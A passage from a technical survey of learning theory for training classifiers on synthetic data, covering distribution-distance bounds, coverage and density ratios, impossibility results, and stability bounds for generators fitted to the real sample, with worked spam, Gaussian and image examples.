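Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and other products as the sources. They ignored λ because one good sentiment classifier probably exists for all products, and they approximated the divergence by training a linear classifier to tell the domains apart. More distant domains gave higher test error, and the weight that minimized the approximate bound also gave low test error. The bound's numerical values were not meaningful, so it is more useful for ranking sources and weights than for guaranteeing a model's error. A linear classifier on their 1,600 features has a VC dimension of 1,601, so even 100,000 real reviews alone would leave the sampling term at about 2.5, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

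### Wrong inputs and wrong labels

A generator can produce the wrong mix of inputs or attach the wrong labels to them. Under the 0-1 loss, the risk gap is at most the TV between the input distributions plus the average difference between the real and synthetic label probabilities. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) includes twice each term in its bound on the excess risk of a model trained only on the other source, which matches the general bound at w = 1.

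The spam generator used so far has the right inputs and wrong labels. A second generator could match P's distribution of labels given the input but reduce two-link emails from 25% to 5% of the mail and increase emails with three or more links from 25% to 45%. Most of the extra emails with three or more links aren't spam, so the best threshold rule on synthetic data flags nothing. That rule has a risk of 0.45 on real data, compared with 0.30 for the best threshold rule.

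| Quantity, for training on unlimited synthetic data alone | Wrong labels | Wrong inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Actual excess risk | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Bound from D (2D) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Bound from total variation (2TV) | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Bound from disagreements, 2(Δ + λ) | 1.25 | 1.80 |

The second generator does harm only because the model class is too simple. The Bayes classifier, which flags only two-link emails, is the best rule no matter how common each kind of email is. If the class contained all 16 possible rules, training on this generator's output would find the Bayes classifier and the excess risk would be zero.

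*Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (Xu, Sun and Cheng, 2023) proves a general version for training on synthetic data alone. If the model class contains the Bayes classifier, and the more likely label at every input is the same in the synthetic data as in the real data, then the best model on synthetic data is also the best on real data, whatever the synthetic input distribution. The label probabilities need not match. If 40% of real one-link emails are spam, a generator that makes 49% of them spam still meets the condition, but one that makes 70% of them spam does not.

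Xu and colleagues obtain this from a bound with three terms. The first measures the difference between the real and synthetic inputs, but only through two functions tied to the best models on each distribution. The second is the error in the synthetic label probabilities, multiplied by the probability that the best model in the class disagrees with the Bayes classifier. The third counts label errors only where the real and synthetic Bayes classifiers disagree. All three terms are zero when the model class contains the Bayes classifier and the real and synthetic Bayes classifiers agree.

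The phrase "whatever the synthetic input distribution" in their statement needs a qualification. If G never produces some kind of input, synthetic data can't determine what the model does there. Mixing in real data removes this gap in principle, because at any w below 1 the mixture covers everything that P covers, and the most likely label for each input is the same as under P. With few real examples, the sampling error in the missing region may still be large. The result also concerns minimizing the 0-1 loss itself, whereas training usually minimizes a substitute such as cross-entropy. With a substitute, having the correct most likely label is enough only if the model can also represent the label probabilities of the training distribution.

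A hospital or bank that releases synthetic data rarely knows which models people will train on it, so Xu and colleagues also bound the worst excess risk over all model classes. In this bound, the input term becomes 2TV, and the label term depends on the typical error in the label probabilities, assuming that few inputs have label probabilities close to 1/2. TV is therefore the right measure of the difference between the input distributions when the model is unknown, but it is often far too strict when the model is known and flexible.

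### Distances within classes and regions

Using W₁ in classification raises a question about units: how far is a spam email from an identical email that isn't spam? *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation* avoids the question by comparing the inputs within each class. If G has the same class proportions as P, and the loss is bounded and L-Lipschitz in the input, then

|R_P(f) − R_G(f)| ≤ L × (average over classes of W₁ between real and synthetic inputs),

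where each class counts in proportion to its frequency. With ε as the largest of the class distances, the bias term in the excess risk is 2wLε. The published theorem prints wLε, but its own proof adds that amount twice.

The condition on class proportions excludes a common use of synthetic data, which is to generate only examples of a rare class. Doing so changes the proportions, so the bound also needs the imbalance term described in the previous section.

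Experiments in the same paper compared two adversarial generators, a standard one and one trained to minimize a Wasserstein distance. On credit card data, the Wasserstein version reduced the distance from about 27,400 to 3,700, but classification scores hardly differed (a macro-F1 of 0.674 against 0.675 when the augmentation strength was 0.5). On forest cover data, it reduced the distance by about 13% but scored somewhat lower (0.730 against 0.751). The bound limits the possible harm but does not predict the score, so these results don't contradict it. One of the classifiers was a random forest, whose predictions are discontinuous and so violate the Lipschitz condition. With only three random seeds, the paper's significance test could not have detected a difference of any size.

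Xu and colleagues found closer agreement between distance and accuracy in a simulation with four generators. The generator whose distribution was nearest to the real one also produced the best linear classifiers, and training the generators on more data tended to reduce the distance and improve accuracy. Distance seems to be a reasonable guide when generators differ in overall quality, but a weaker one when they make different kinds of error.

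Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data*, measure the difference in the model's outputs instead of its inputs. They divide the space of examples into K regions and, within each region, compute the average distance between the model's outputs on real and on synthetic examples. Their bound limits R_P(f) by the sum of

- the model's synthetic risk, R_G(f)
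- a correction for regions that have different shares of the real and synthetic samples
- L times the average output distance plus the amount by which outputs vary within a region, where the loss is L-Lipschitz in the model's output
- a sampling term of C(1/√n + 1/√m) × √(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/δ)), where C is the largest possible loss.

Every region with a real example must also contain a synthetic one, and m is the number of synthetic examples in those regions. This bound is appealing because P and G can be far apart as long as the model behaves similarly on both. Nguyen and colleagues turned the bound's terms into a training objective, which improved few-shot image classification on several datasets.

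This measure compares every real example with every synthetic one in the region, so it can be above zero even when P and G are identical. For example, if a model's output is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 within a region, two independent examples differ by 1/3 on average. Smaller regions reduce this difference but raise K, which increases the sampling term. With ten regions, 160 real examples and unlimited synthetic ones, that term is already 0.36 at 95% confidence for a loss of at most 1. The bound is also on risk rather than excess risk, so it doesn't show how much worse the model is than the best in its class.

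### Matching only low-order marginals

Privacy-preserving generators for tabular data often try to match only the marginals of the distribution, which are the joint distributions of small sets of columns. A generator that preserves marginals of order 3 gets every combination of three columns right, such as age, income and diagnosis, but may be wrong about how four columns interact.

A generator that matches only low-order marginals can be harmless even when TV is large. Suppose three features are independent coin tosses with values 1 and −1, and the label is their product. Any three of the four columns look like independent coin tosses, so a generator that tosses four independent coins matches every marginal up to order 3. Half of its labels are wrong, and TV is 0.5. Yet for logistic regression, the real and synthetic risks are equal at every setting of the weights, so D is zero. This is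 because the logistic loss depends on the label only through a term in which the label multiplies one feature at a time, and marginals of order 2 determine the average of that term. A decision tree that computes the product could predict the real labels without error, but it would learn nothing from this generator.

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Excess Risk for Linear Models*, analyse linear models trained on such data alone. Their measure is excess empirical risk, the extra loss on the real sample compared with a model fitted to that sample, so it leaves out the sampling error of the real data. Suppose there are p features, the inputs and weights have length at most 1, and the record counts in each marginal up to order k differ by at most ν in total. For a loss with a fixed Lipschitz constant, the excess is at most of the order of

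1/√(k − 1) + (3p)^(k−1) × ν/n.

The proof approximates the loss by a polynomial of degree k − 1. Each term involves at most k columns, counting the label, so the marginals determine its average. The first part of the bound is the approximation error, and the second is the effect of imperfect marginals. For logistic regression, the first part improves to 1/(k − 1).

Raising k reduces the first part slowly but increases the second very quickly. For the Adult census data, which have 14 features and 48,842 records, the second part at k = 4 is below 1 only if ν is less than one record, ignoring constants. In experiments on six datasets, the actual losses were much smaller. At the weakest privacy setting, synthetic data reduced the accuracy of logistic regression by less than one percentage point on five datasets and by 2.2 points on the sixth, which has only 303 records.

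Zhou and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a better generator can't remove the first part. They consider generators that are given only approximate marginals, with the number of features and the order k both growing slowly with n. For any such generator, there is a data distribution on which the excess is at least of order 1/(ln n)³. Their upper bound in the same setting is of order √(ln ln n / ln n). They call the bounds nearly tight because both are powers of 1/ln n, up to smaller factors. At a million records, however, the two expressions are about 0.0004 and 0.44 before constants, so the bounds show that some error can remain but give little information about its size.

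### Comparing the measures

The table uses the 0-1 loss for the disagreement measure and general losses elsewhere.

| Measure | Limit it gives | Assumption | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Risk gap ≤ M·TV | Loss between 0 and M | How far apart examples are, and whether the model responds to the difference |
| Wasserstein-1 | Risk gap ≤ L·W₁ | Loss composed with the model is L-Lipschitz | Abrupt changes in predictions, including those in regions without coverage |
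| Disagreement between models | Risk gap ≤ Δ + λ | Limited model class, with one model that does well on both distributions | Label differences, except through λ, which noisy labels inflate |
| Wasserstein-1 within classes | Risk gap ≤ L × average class distance | Bounded loss, L-Lipschitz in the input; real class proportions | Errors in the class proportions |
| Output distance within regions | Bound on real risk | Loss L-Lipschitz in the output; synthetic examples in every region with real ones | Excess risk, and the fact that a perfect generator has no bias |
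| Marginals up to order k | Excess empirical risk of order 1/√(k − 1) if the marginals match exactly | Linear model with bounded weights and a Lipschitz loss | Interactions among more than k columns, and the sampling error of the real data |

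## When synthetic data miss part of the real distribution

Synthetic data can't determine what a model does with real inputs that the generator never produces. Some guarantees therefore require the synthetic distribution to cover all of the real one, and others assume a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change between inputs it has seen and those it hasn't.

### Coverage and the density ratio

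G covers P if every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under G. This condition is called absolute continuity of P with respect to G. When it holds, the density ratio dP/dG is how many times as common an input is in real data as in synthetic data. The spam generator with the wrong inputs, from the previous section, reduces two-link emails from 25% of mail to 5%, so their ratio is 5. The ratio is 25/45, or about 0.56, for emails with three or more links and 1 for the rest. Multiplying each synthetic example's loss by its ratio and averaging gives the real risk, so a mistake on two-link emails adds five times as much to the real risk as to the synthetic risk.

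Suppose a generator never produces two-link emails and produces the other three kinds equally often. The ratio for two-link emails would be 0.25/0, which is undefined, so coverage fails.

Image researchers also use "coverage" for a measured quantity. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a study of text-to-image models as sources of training data, computes it as the fraction of real images that have at least one generated image nearby in a feature space. A generator could score 100% on this measure and still assign zero probability to the set of real images.

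Strict coverage is hard to establish for modern generators. Odunlami and colleagues point out that adversarial generators and variational autoencoders turn a short random vector into a full image, so their outputs probably occupy a set of lower dimension than real images. In that case G misses nearly all of P. Diffusion models and normalizing flows may give positive density to every possible image, but nobody can check this in realistic settings.

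### Learning rates when coverage holds

Odunlami and colleagues study a binary classifier trained only on m synthetic examples. They assume covariate shift, so P and G share a labeling rule and differ only in their input distributions. They consider three cases, in which the generator covers all, part or none of P, and measure excess error relative to the Bayes classifier.

The proof for full coverage starts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the extra logarithmic loss from using the model's label probabilities instead of the true ones. With high probability, its average over synthetic inputs is at most a + b, where a is the divergence of the best model in the class and b is a sampling term of order 1/√m. If the density ratio never exceeds C, the average over real inputs is at most C times larger. Standard inequalities then turn the divergence into classification error:

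excess error ≤ √(2C(a + b)).

With C = 1, this is the guarantee for a model trained on m real examples. C doesn't depend on m, so the bound shrinks at the same rate for synthetic data as for real data, which is m^(−1/4) when a is zero. Matching the bound for real data can still take many more synthetic examples. For the spam generator with a ratio of 5, it takes 25 times as many, because b falls only as 1/√m.

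A density ratio can also be finite almost everywhere and have no upper limit. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, give the example of real inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and synthetic inputs whose density is proportional to a power of |x|. Synthetic inputs become very rare near zero, and the ratio grows without limit there. For such cases, Odunlami and colleagues assume only that the ratio has a finite s-th moment, meaning that the average of (dP/dG)^s over synthetic inputs is finite for some s above 1. Hölder's inequality then gives

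excess error ≲ (a + b)^((s − 1)/(2s)).

The exponent is close to 1/2 when s is large, 1/4 when s = 2, and close to 0 when s is just above 1. With s = 2 and a = 0, the bound shrinks as m^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many examples, compared with 16 times for a bounded ratio. A synthetic density proportional to |x| has finite moments only for s below 2, so its exponent is just under 1/4.

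A slower upper bound doesn't prove that learning is slower. *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* (2024) analyses nearest-neighbour regression on inputs with exponential tails. If the synthetic tail is lighter than the real one, the ratio of real to synthetic density is unbounded, but training on synthetic data can still reach the best possible rate. For a Lipschitz regression function, this holds as long as the synthetic tail decays less than 1.5 times as fast as the real tail.

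### A classifier that synthetic data cannot rule out

When coverage fails, a theorem of Lebesgue divides the inputs into a covered region and a missed region, where the missed region has probability zero under G. Odunlami and colleagues use this division to construct an adversarial classifier:

1. In the covered region, it predicts the more likely label, as the Bayes classifier does.
2. In the missed region, it predicts the less likely label.
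3. It differs from the Bayes classifier only where G has probability zero, so the two have the same synthetic error.
4. In the missed region it is wrong as often as any classifier can be.

For example, when the generator omits two-link emails, the rules "flag nothing" and "flag only two-link emails" both have a synthetic risk of 0.30, but their real risks are 0.45 and 0.25. A model class with all 16 possible rules contains both. No number of synthetic emails can separate the two rules, whether the emails are used for training or held out for testing, because none of them has two links.

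A neural network may be unable to represent the adversarial classifier exactly, but the argument still works if some network in the class agrees with it except on inputs with probability at most ε under both P and G. That network's synthetic error is within ε of the Bayes error, and its error in the missed region is within ε of the maximum. If G misses all of P, its real error is at least 1 − ε minus the Bayes error. A more expressive model class can come closer to this worst case, even though it also reduces the approximation error.

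Missing a region adds at most that region's real probability to the excess risk. Missing two-link emails adds 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.20, and missing a region with 1% of real inputs adds at most 0.01. Total variation distance accounts for this because it is never smaller than the missed probability. Wasserstein distance does not, because shrinking the shift between the two grids in the previous section brings W₁ arbitrarily close to zero without making the adversarial classifier any better.

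### The Lipschitz condition

The adversarial classifier has to reverse its predictions abruptly at the edge of the missed region. A Lipschitz condition prevents this. Suppose the model's log-odds f (the logarithm of the odds it gives to label 1) changes by at most L_f per unit of distance, and the true log-odds f* by at most L*. The true label probabilities must also stay away from 0 and 1. Take a synthetic input x where the model predicts the more likely label. Neither f nor f* can change sign within a distance of

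r(x) = min(|f(x)|/L_f, |f*(x)|/L*),

so the model also predicts the more likely label at every real input closer than that. Its excess error is at most the probability that a real input lies outside all these neighbourhoods. The bound therefore charges only for real inputs that are out of reach of the synthetic ones, and it can be small even with no coverage at all.

In one simulation by Odunlami and colleagues, synthetic inputs fill a disk of radius 1 and real inputs lie in the surrounding ring, out to radius 1.1. The true log-odds is four times an input's height above the horizontal axis, up to a cap. A model with L_f = 4 that has learned the log-odds exactly on the disk can predict the less likely class on at most about 2% of the ring, near the two places where the decision boundary crosses it, so its excess error is at most about 0.02.

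In practice nobody knows f* or L*, so this bound explains why training might work but can't certify a particular model. A second version replaces the neighbourhoods with a distance, W₁. It bounds the excess error by a term of the order of √(a + b + L·W₁), where L combines the slopes of the model and the label rule. The square root makes this bound loose. For example, if a and b are zero and L = 1, a W₁ of 0.01 gives a bound of the order of 0.1. Making the model smoother reduces L but can increase a, because a very smooth model may not fit the data.

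### Simulations and generated images

Odunlami and colleagues first tested full coverage, with real inputs in a ring and synthetic inputs across a disk that contained the ring. They trained small networks on each kind of data with 100 random seeds and evaluated them all on real data. Error fell at similar rates for both kinds of data and was slightly lower with real data. Results from small synthetic samples varied much more from run to run because few of the synthetic points landed in the ring. The researchers recommend using far more synthetic examples than one would use real ones.

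The next experiment started with identical real and synthetic distributions and moved the synthetic inputs away. Moving them across the decision boundary removed one class from the training set, and the error jumped from the Bayes level to random guessing almost in a single step. At a shift of about 0.225, the best runs were still at the Bayes error and the worst were already at chance. When the inputs moved along the boundary, both classes remained in the training set, and the median error stayed well below chance even after the distributions had separated completely. The direction of the shift relative to the decision boundary mattered more than its size, but in real problems that direction is unknown.

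In a realistic test, the same researchers used all 10,400 images from eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model captioned each image, and the captions became prompts for FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. The first three each recreated the full set and HunyuanImage produced 1,000 images, for a total of 32,200. A classifier built on a pretrained vision network separated real from generated images almost perfectly.

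Only perfect separation of the two distributions would prove that G misses all of P. For example, two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 6 apart cover each other, yet the best classifier tells them apart 99.9% of the time. However, their average squared density ratio is about 4 × 10¹⁵, which makes the guarantee for covered distributions vacuous at any practical sample size. The image result is therefore good evidence that this guarantee doesn't help here, whether or not coverage technically holds.

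Odunlami and colleagues then trained networks on correctly labelled generated images together with real images whose labels they had inverted. The resulting classifier had an error of up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. This confirms that a realistic network can represent something close to the adversarial classifier. It doesn't show that training on synthetic data would produce one, because the real images were deliberately mislabelled.

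Ordinary training gave much better results. The group trained 90 architectures from 14 families, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, on generated images alone. For each generator, real and synthetic test errors were strongly linearly related, with an r² of up to 0.92 (for Qwen-Image). If the two distributions barely overlap, the data can't explain this relation, so the group attributes it to the inductive biases of neural networks, their built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

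The correlation fits a wider pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on the training distribution correlates strongly with accuracy on shifted distributions for many models and datasets, though the correlation is weaker for some shifts. But *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. Generated images could plausibly have both problems if the generator sometimes draws the wrong animal and leaves artefacts in the background.

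Excess risk could be large even if real and synthetic error were perfectly correlated. If every model's real error were 20 percentage points above its synthetic error, r² would be 1 and synthetic tests would rank the models correctly, yet all of them would perform poorly on real data. The worst case seems very unlikely under ordinary training, but no theorem excludes it, and measuring the gap between real and synthetic error for a given model requires labelled real data.

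### Learning without real labels

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can avoid this problem in general, even if it sees unlabelled real inputs. Their learner has labelled examples from one distribution, here G, and unlabelled inputs from P.

In their main example, inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are synthetic inputs with label 0, and the even-numbered points are real inputs with label 1. The shared label rule holds because the two distributions have no inputs in common. For threshold classifiers, the disagreement measure Δ from the previous section shrinks to zero as the spacing does. Yet a threshold that classifies every synthetic point correctly misclassifies nearly all the real ones.

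The proof uses a second possible world in which the real points have label 0. The learner receives the same data in both worlds. Any prediction for a real point that is right in one world is wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 1 and at least one is 1/2 or more. So for every algorithm and every sample size, there is a label rule for which the real error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. A second theorem gives the same result when some model in the class does well on both distributions (a small λ) but Δ is large. A general guarantee therefore requires both a small Δ and a small λ, and the shared label rule can't replace either.

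Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that giving every missing point a tiny probability wouldn't change the outcome in these examples, because a finite synthetic sample would almost never include those points. They also show that reweighting synthetic examples to resemble the real inputs can reduce the error from 1 to 0 in one problem and raise it from 0 to 1 in another, even when both problems have the same training data.

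In later results, the difficulty comes from the relation between the two regions rather than the size of the model class. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers any class of at least three classifiers on an infinite set of inputs. For any number of training points, some choice of those points leaves every learner unable to identify at least one of the classifiers. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of those examples can be unlabelled real inputs.

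### Adding labelled real examples

In the odd-and-even example, a single labelled real point would be enough to tell which of the two worlds is the true one. More generally, if P is the real distribution and G the synthetic one, the mixture (1 − w)P + wG covers P whenever w is below 1, and the density ratio of P to the mixture is at most 1/(1 − w). *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2021) states this bound for mixtures in general. At w = 0.9, no input is more than ten times as common in real data as in the mixture.

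This restores the guarantee for bounded ratios, but the guarantee can't show any benefit from the synthetic data. Under plain pooling, the ratio is at most C = (n + m)/n, and the sampling term b is of order 1/√(n + m). Their product is of order √(n + m)/n, which increases with m and is never below the 1/√n for real data alone. This happens because the guarantee applies the worst ratio to every input, although the ratio is that high only in the missed region.

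If the synthetic data miss a region that has probability ε under the real distribution, about εn of n real examples fall in that region, and the chance that none do is (1 − ε)^n. For a region containing 1% of real inputs, that chance is 37% with 100 real examples and drops to 5% with about 300. Adding synthetic examples does not change it.

Kpotufe and Martinet derive rates that include both samples, under a shared label rule. They compare the probabilities that G and P give to a small ball of radius r around a real input. The transfer exponent γ is the smallest number for which G's probability is always at least a constant times r^γ times P's. Take two-dimensional real inputs spread fairly evenly, a Lipschitz label probability, and few inputs whose label probability is close to 1/2 (a noise exponent of 1). The best achievable excess error in the worst case is then of order

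(m^(4/(4 + γ)) + n)^(−1/2).

If the density ratio is bounded, γ is zero and synthetic examples are as valuable as real ones, up to a constant factor. At γ = 1, a million synthetic examples are worth about 63,000 real ones. If synthetic inputs never come near some real inputs, γ is infinite, and any number of synthetic examples is worth about one real example.

This measure also shows that a smooth problem may not require strict coverage. If real inputs lie on a surface inside a volume that synthetic inputs fill, coverage fails because the surface has probability zero under G, but γ is only 1 because synthetic examples land close to every part of the surface. If synthetic inputs have the lower dimension instead, as is likely with adversarial generators, γ is infinite.

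An infinite γ is too pessimistic when the missed region is small. If γ is finite except in a region with real probability ε, Kpotufe and Martinet's bound becomes, ignoring constants,

(m^(4/(4 + γ)) + n)^(−1/2) + min(ε, (1 + n)^(−1/2)).

Synthetic data reduce only the first term. With ε = 0.05, the second term stays at 0.05 until there are about 400 real examples and then falls as 1/√n.

These rates are for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which can treat each region separately. A simple model can't, so its excess risk depends more on the synthetic weight. With the generator that omits two-link emails, choosing among all 16 rules finds the Bayes classifier at any synthetic weight below 1, given enough real data. A threshold rule can't flag two-link emails without also flagging those with more links. Above a synthetic weight of 9/13, or about 0.69, "flag nothing" has the lowest mixture risk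 of the five threshold rules, and the excess risk stays at 0.15 however much data of both kinds there is. With 20 real emails, plain pooling exceeds that weight once there are 46 synthetic emails.

*A Tale of Tails* (2024) covers the case where generated data lack the rare examples in the tail of the real distribution and real data make up a fixed fraction of the mix. As the total amount of data grows, the test loss plateaus, then falls again at the rate for real data. The paper also reports that adding real examples only from the tail can help if they come from just beyond the point where the generator's tail ends. Examples from much further out do not help, because they leave a gap between themselves and the generated data.

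## When the generator is fitted to the same real data

Most of the results so far assume that the generator is independent of the real sample. A hospital whose only data is 100 patient records can't meet this assumption, because it has to use the same records to fit the generator and train the model.

### Where independence fails

Given the real sample, the synthetic examples are independent draws from the fitted generator G. Across repeated real samples, they are dependent because they all share whatever error G picked up from its sample. The real examples share that error too.

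The split of the excess risk into 2wD + 2U still holds because it is pure algebra and applies to each sample separately, with D measured for the generator fitted to that sample. But the limit on U fails. Konstantinov and Lampert's version requires that changing one real example moves the weighted objective by at most (1 − w)M/n, where M is the largest possible loss. With a fitted generator, the same change may alter every synthetic example, so the objective can move by as much as (1 − w)M/n + wM, and the wM term does not shrink as n grows.

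Conditioning on the fitted generator doesn't solve the problem, because the real examples are then no longer independent draws from P. For instance, if the average of the 100 real examples can be computed from the generator, any 99 of them determine the last one.

Zheng and colleagues also found that two kinds of existing bounds for dependent data don't help here. Stability bounds for time series assume that every position in the sequence has the same distribution, which isn't true of a real sample followed by a synthetic one. Other bounds use a graph that links dependent examples. In this setting every synthetic example is linked to every real one, so when m is proportional to n, the bound grows as √n instead of shrinking.

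### The Gaussian mean with a fitted generator

We can calculate the size of the effect exactly in the mean-estimation problem. As before, the real data are n draws from a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate. The generator now draws its points from a Gaussian with the same variances, centred on the average of the real sample, so its only error is the difference between that average and the true mean.

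Under plain pooling, the estimate equals the real average plus w times the average of the synthetic noise. The real average contributes d/n to the expected excess risk. The synthetic noise is independent of it and has an average squared length of d/m, so it contributes w²d/m. Since w = m/(n + m), the excess risk is

d/n + m·d/(n + m)².

For d = 10 and n = 100, the table compares this with two wrong predictions. One treats the synthetic points as fresh real data and gives d/(n + m). The other uses the earlier formula for an independent generator, w²δ² + d/(n + m), with δ² set to d/n, the typical squared error of the generator's mean.

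| Synthetic examples, m | Actual excess risk | Predicted for fresh real data | Predicted for an independent generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 0.108 | 0.009 | 0.092 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |

Adding synthetic data never reduces the error in this case. The error is highest at m = n, where it is 25% higher than with real data alone. As m grows beyond n, the synthetic noise averages out and the estimate approaches the average of the real data.

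The calculation in the last column is the more dangerous mistake because it does account for the generator's bias. It omits the correlation between the errors of the real and synthetic averages, which adds 2w(1 − w)d/n to the excess risk, or 0.05 at m = 100. Its prediction of 0.075 would be correct if the generator had been fitted to a different set of 100 real examples, because the synthetic data would then add new information.

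### A stability bound for fitted generators

The main theorem of Zheng and colleagues accounts for this dependence for any bounded loss and any uniformly stable learning algorithm. It assumes plain pooling and treats the fitted generator as a deterministic function of the real sample. With high probability, the gap between the model's average loss on all n + m training examples and its real risk is at most on the order of the sum of the four terms in the table, which omits factors that depend on the failure probability. Here β is the stability constant for a training set of n + m examples.

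| Term | Size | As m grows with n fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence between P and G | wM·TV | Rises to M·TV |
| Sampling | (1 − w)M/√n + wM/√m | Falls to zero |
| Stability of the learning algorithm | β[(1 − w)(√m + log n) + w log m] | Falls to zero if β is of order 1/(n + m) |
| Sensitivity of the generator | (1 − w)M·S·log n | Falls to zero |

S is the sensitivity of the generator to one real example. Replacing one example in the real sample and refitting the generator can change the distribution of the entire set of m synthetic examples. S is the largest total variation distance between the old and new distributions over the n possible positions of the replaced example.

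The divergence term comes from the same identity as the bias in the general bound. The rest of the proof works around the dependence in stages:

1. Hold the real sample fixed. The synthetic examples are then independent, and the usual stability argument limits the gap between their average loss and R_G.
2. For the real examples, replace the random synthetic set with its average effect. Each synthetic example has a small influence on the trained model, so this costs only the term (1 − w)√m·β.
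3. What remains depends on the real examples alone, and those are independent. Replacing one of them changes the trained model directly, by an amount that β limits, and indirectly through the generator, by an amount of order M·S.

With m = 0, the bound becomes the standard one for real data, of order β log n + M/√n.

A generator that copies random training examples has high sensitivity. Its S equals the chance that the replaced example appears in the synthetic set, which is 63% when m = n = 100. For the Gaussian generator above, replacing a typical example at the same sample sizes gives a distance of about 0.18. Both values approach 1 as m grows, because a very large synthetic set makes even a tiny change in the generator detectable. But the sensitivity term also contains 1 − w, the share of real data, which shrinks faster than S grows. Even with S = 1, the term drops to the level of M/√n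 once m is about n^1.5 × log n. For 1,000 real examples, that is about 220,000 synthetic ones, ignoring constants. Zheng and colleagues introduced this measure of sensitivity and knew of no earlier study of it, so few values are known for practical generators.

This theorem bounds the gap between training risk and real risk, not the excess risk. In the Gaussian example with real data alone, the expected training loss is 9.9 and the expected real risk is 10.1, a gap of 0.2. With unlimited synthetic data, the training loss rises to 10.0 and the real risk stays at 10.1. The gap halves, but the estimate and its excess risk don't change. Kua and Song bound the excess risk by applying the theorem twice, the second time to an algorithm that ignores its data.

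### When the learning rate can improve

As m grows, every term except the divergence vanishes and the bound approaches M·TV. Zheng and colleagues compare this with the bound for real data alone and find that augmentation gives a faster rate if TV shrinks faster than the larger of 1/√n and β_n log n, where β_n is the stability constant for n examples. For a stable algorithm with β_n of order 1/n, the larger is 1/√n, so with 10,000 real examples TV would have to be well below 0.01, ignoring constants. The condition is easier to meet for an unstable algorithm, because its bound with real data alone is worse.

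They also define an efficient amount of synthetic data as the smallest m at which the other terms are no larger than the divergence term. Generating more than this takes more computation without improving the rate.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that augmentation can't improve the rate if TV does not shrink fast enough. This conclusion is about the upper bound, and they prove no matching lower bound, so the actual error could still shrink faster.

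The first application is a mixture of two Gaussians. The labels 1 and −1 are equally likely, and the inputs for each label are spread around one of two opposite centres, with the same variance in every direction. The classifier is linear, with weights equal to the average of label times input. The generator estimates the two centres and the variance of each coordinate from the same sample. This setting is nearly ideal for a generator, because it has the right form and only a few numbers to estimate. Yet its TV shrinks only as √(d/n), up to logarithms, which is no faster than the sampling error. The bound is therefore of order 1/√n with or without synthetic data, apart from logarithmic factors. (For m proportional to n, the main text and the proof give different powers of the logarithm, but the conclusion is the same.) For a fixed n, synthetic data can lower the bound by at most a constant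 factor, though the reduction may be substantial when d is large and the bound is high.

The second application is a neural network trained with images from a separate generative adversarial network for each class. Existing theory for these generators only guarantees that TV shrinks as (log n/n)^(1/4). The bound with real data alone is of order 1/√n, so augmentation makes the bound worse. At n = 50,000, ignoring constants, (log n/n)^(1/4) is about 0.12 and 1/√n is about 0.0045.

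This result needs more caution than the first. The slow rate is an upper limit on the generator's error, and real generators may do better. The limit applies only if some setting of the generator's parameters reproduces P exactly. The proof also assumes the classifier's output is a smooth function of its weights, but the networks it describes use ReLU units, which have a kink at zero.

### Simulations and image experiments

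Zheng and colleagues simulated the Gaussian mixture 1,000 times for each setting and measured the gap between training error and test error. In one dimension, with 20 to 500 real examples and up to 50 synthetic examples for each real one, the gap fell at close to the 1/√n rate, and training without synthetic data was always best or nearly best. With ten real examples and up to 100 dimensions, the gap grew in proportion to the dimension d, and synthetic data greatly reduced it when d was large.

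The second result probably doesn't show a benefit for small samples. If the two labels are equally frequent in the real sample, unlimited synthetic data give exactly the same linear classifier as the real data alone. The expected gap between training loss and real risk still falls from d/n to zero, because the training loss rises to match the real risk. With d = 100 and n = 10, the gap falls from 10 to zero although no prediction changes.

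The image experiments avoid this problem because they report test accuracy. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and three sizes of ResNet, a standard image classifier. The generators were a basic adversarial network (cDCGAN), a much stronger one (StyleGAN2-ADA) and a diffusion model (EDM). Each classifier was trained with and without standard augmentation, which randomly shifts and mirrors the real images. The table shows the test accuracy of the largest classifier, ResNet-50, in percent.

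| Generator | Standard augmentation | No synthetic images | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDCGAN | No | 82.85 | 87.49 | 88.59 | 85.20 |
| cDCGAN | Yes | 94.69 | 94.43 | 93.86 | 92.63 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | No | 82.85 | 90.85 | 92.29 | 91.61 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | Yes | 94.69 | 94.74 | 95.04 | 94.28 |
| EDM | No | 82.85 | 93.29 | 95.29 | 96.64 |
| EDM | Yes | 94.69 | 96.09 | 96.87 | 97.74 |

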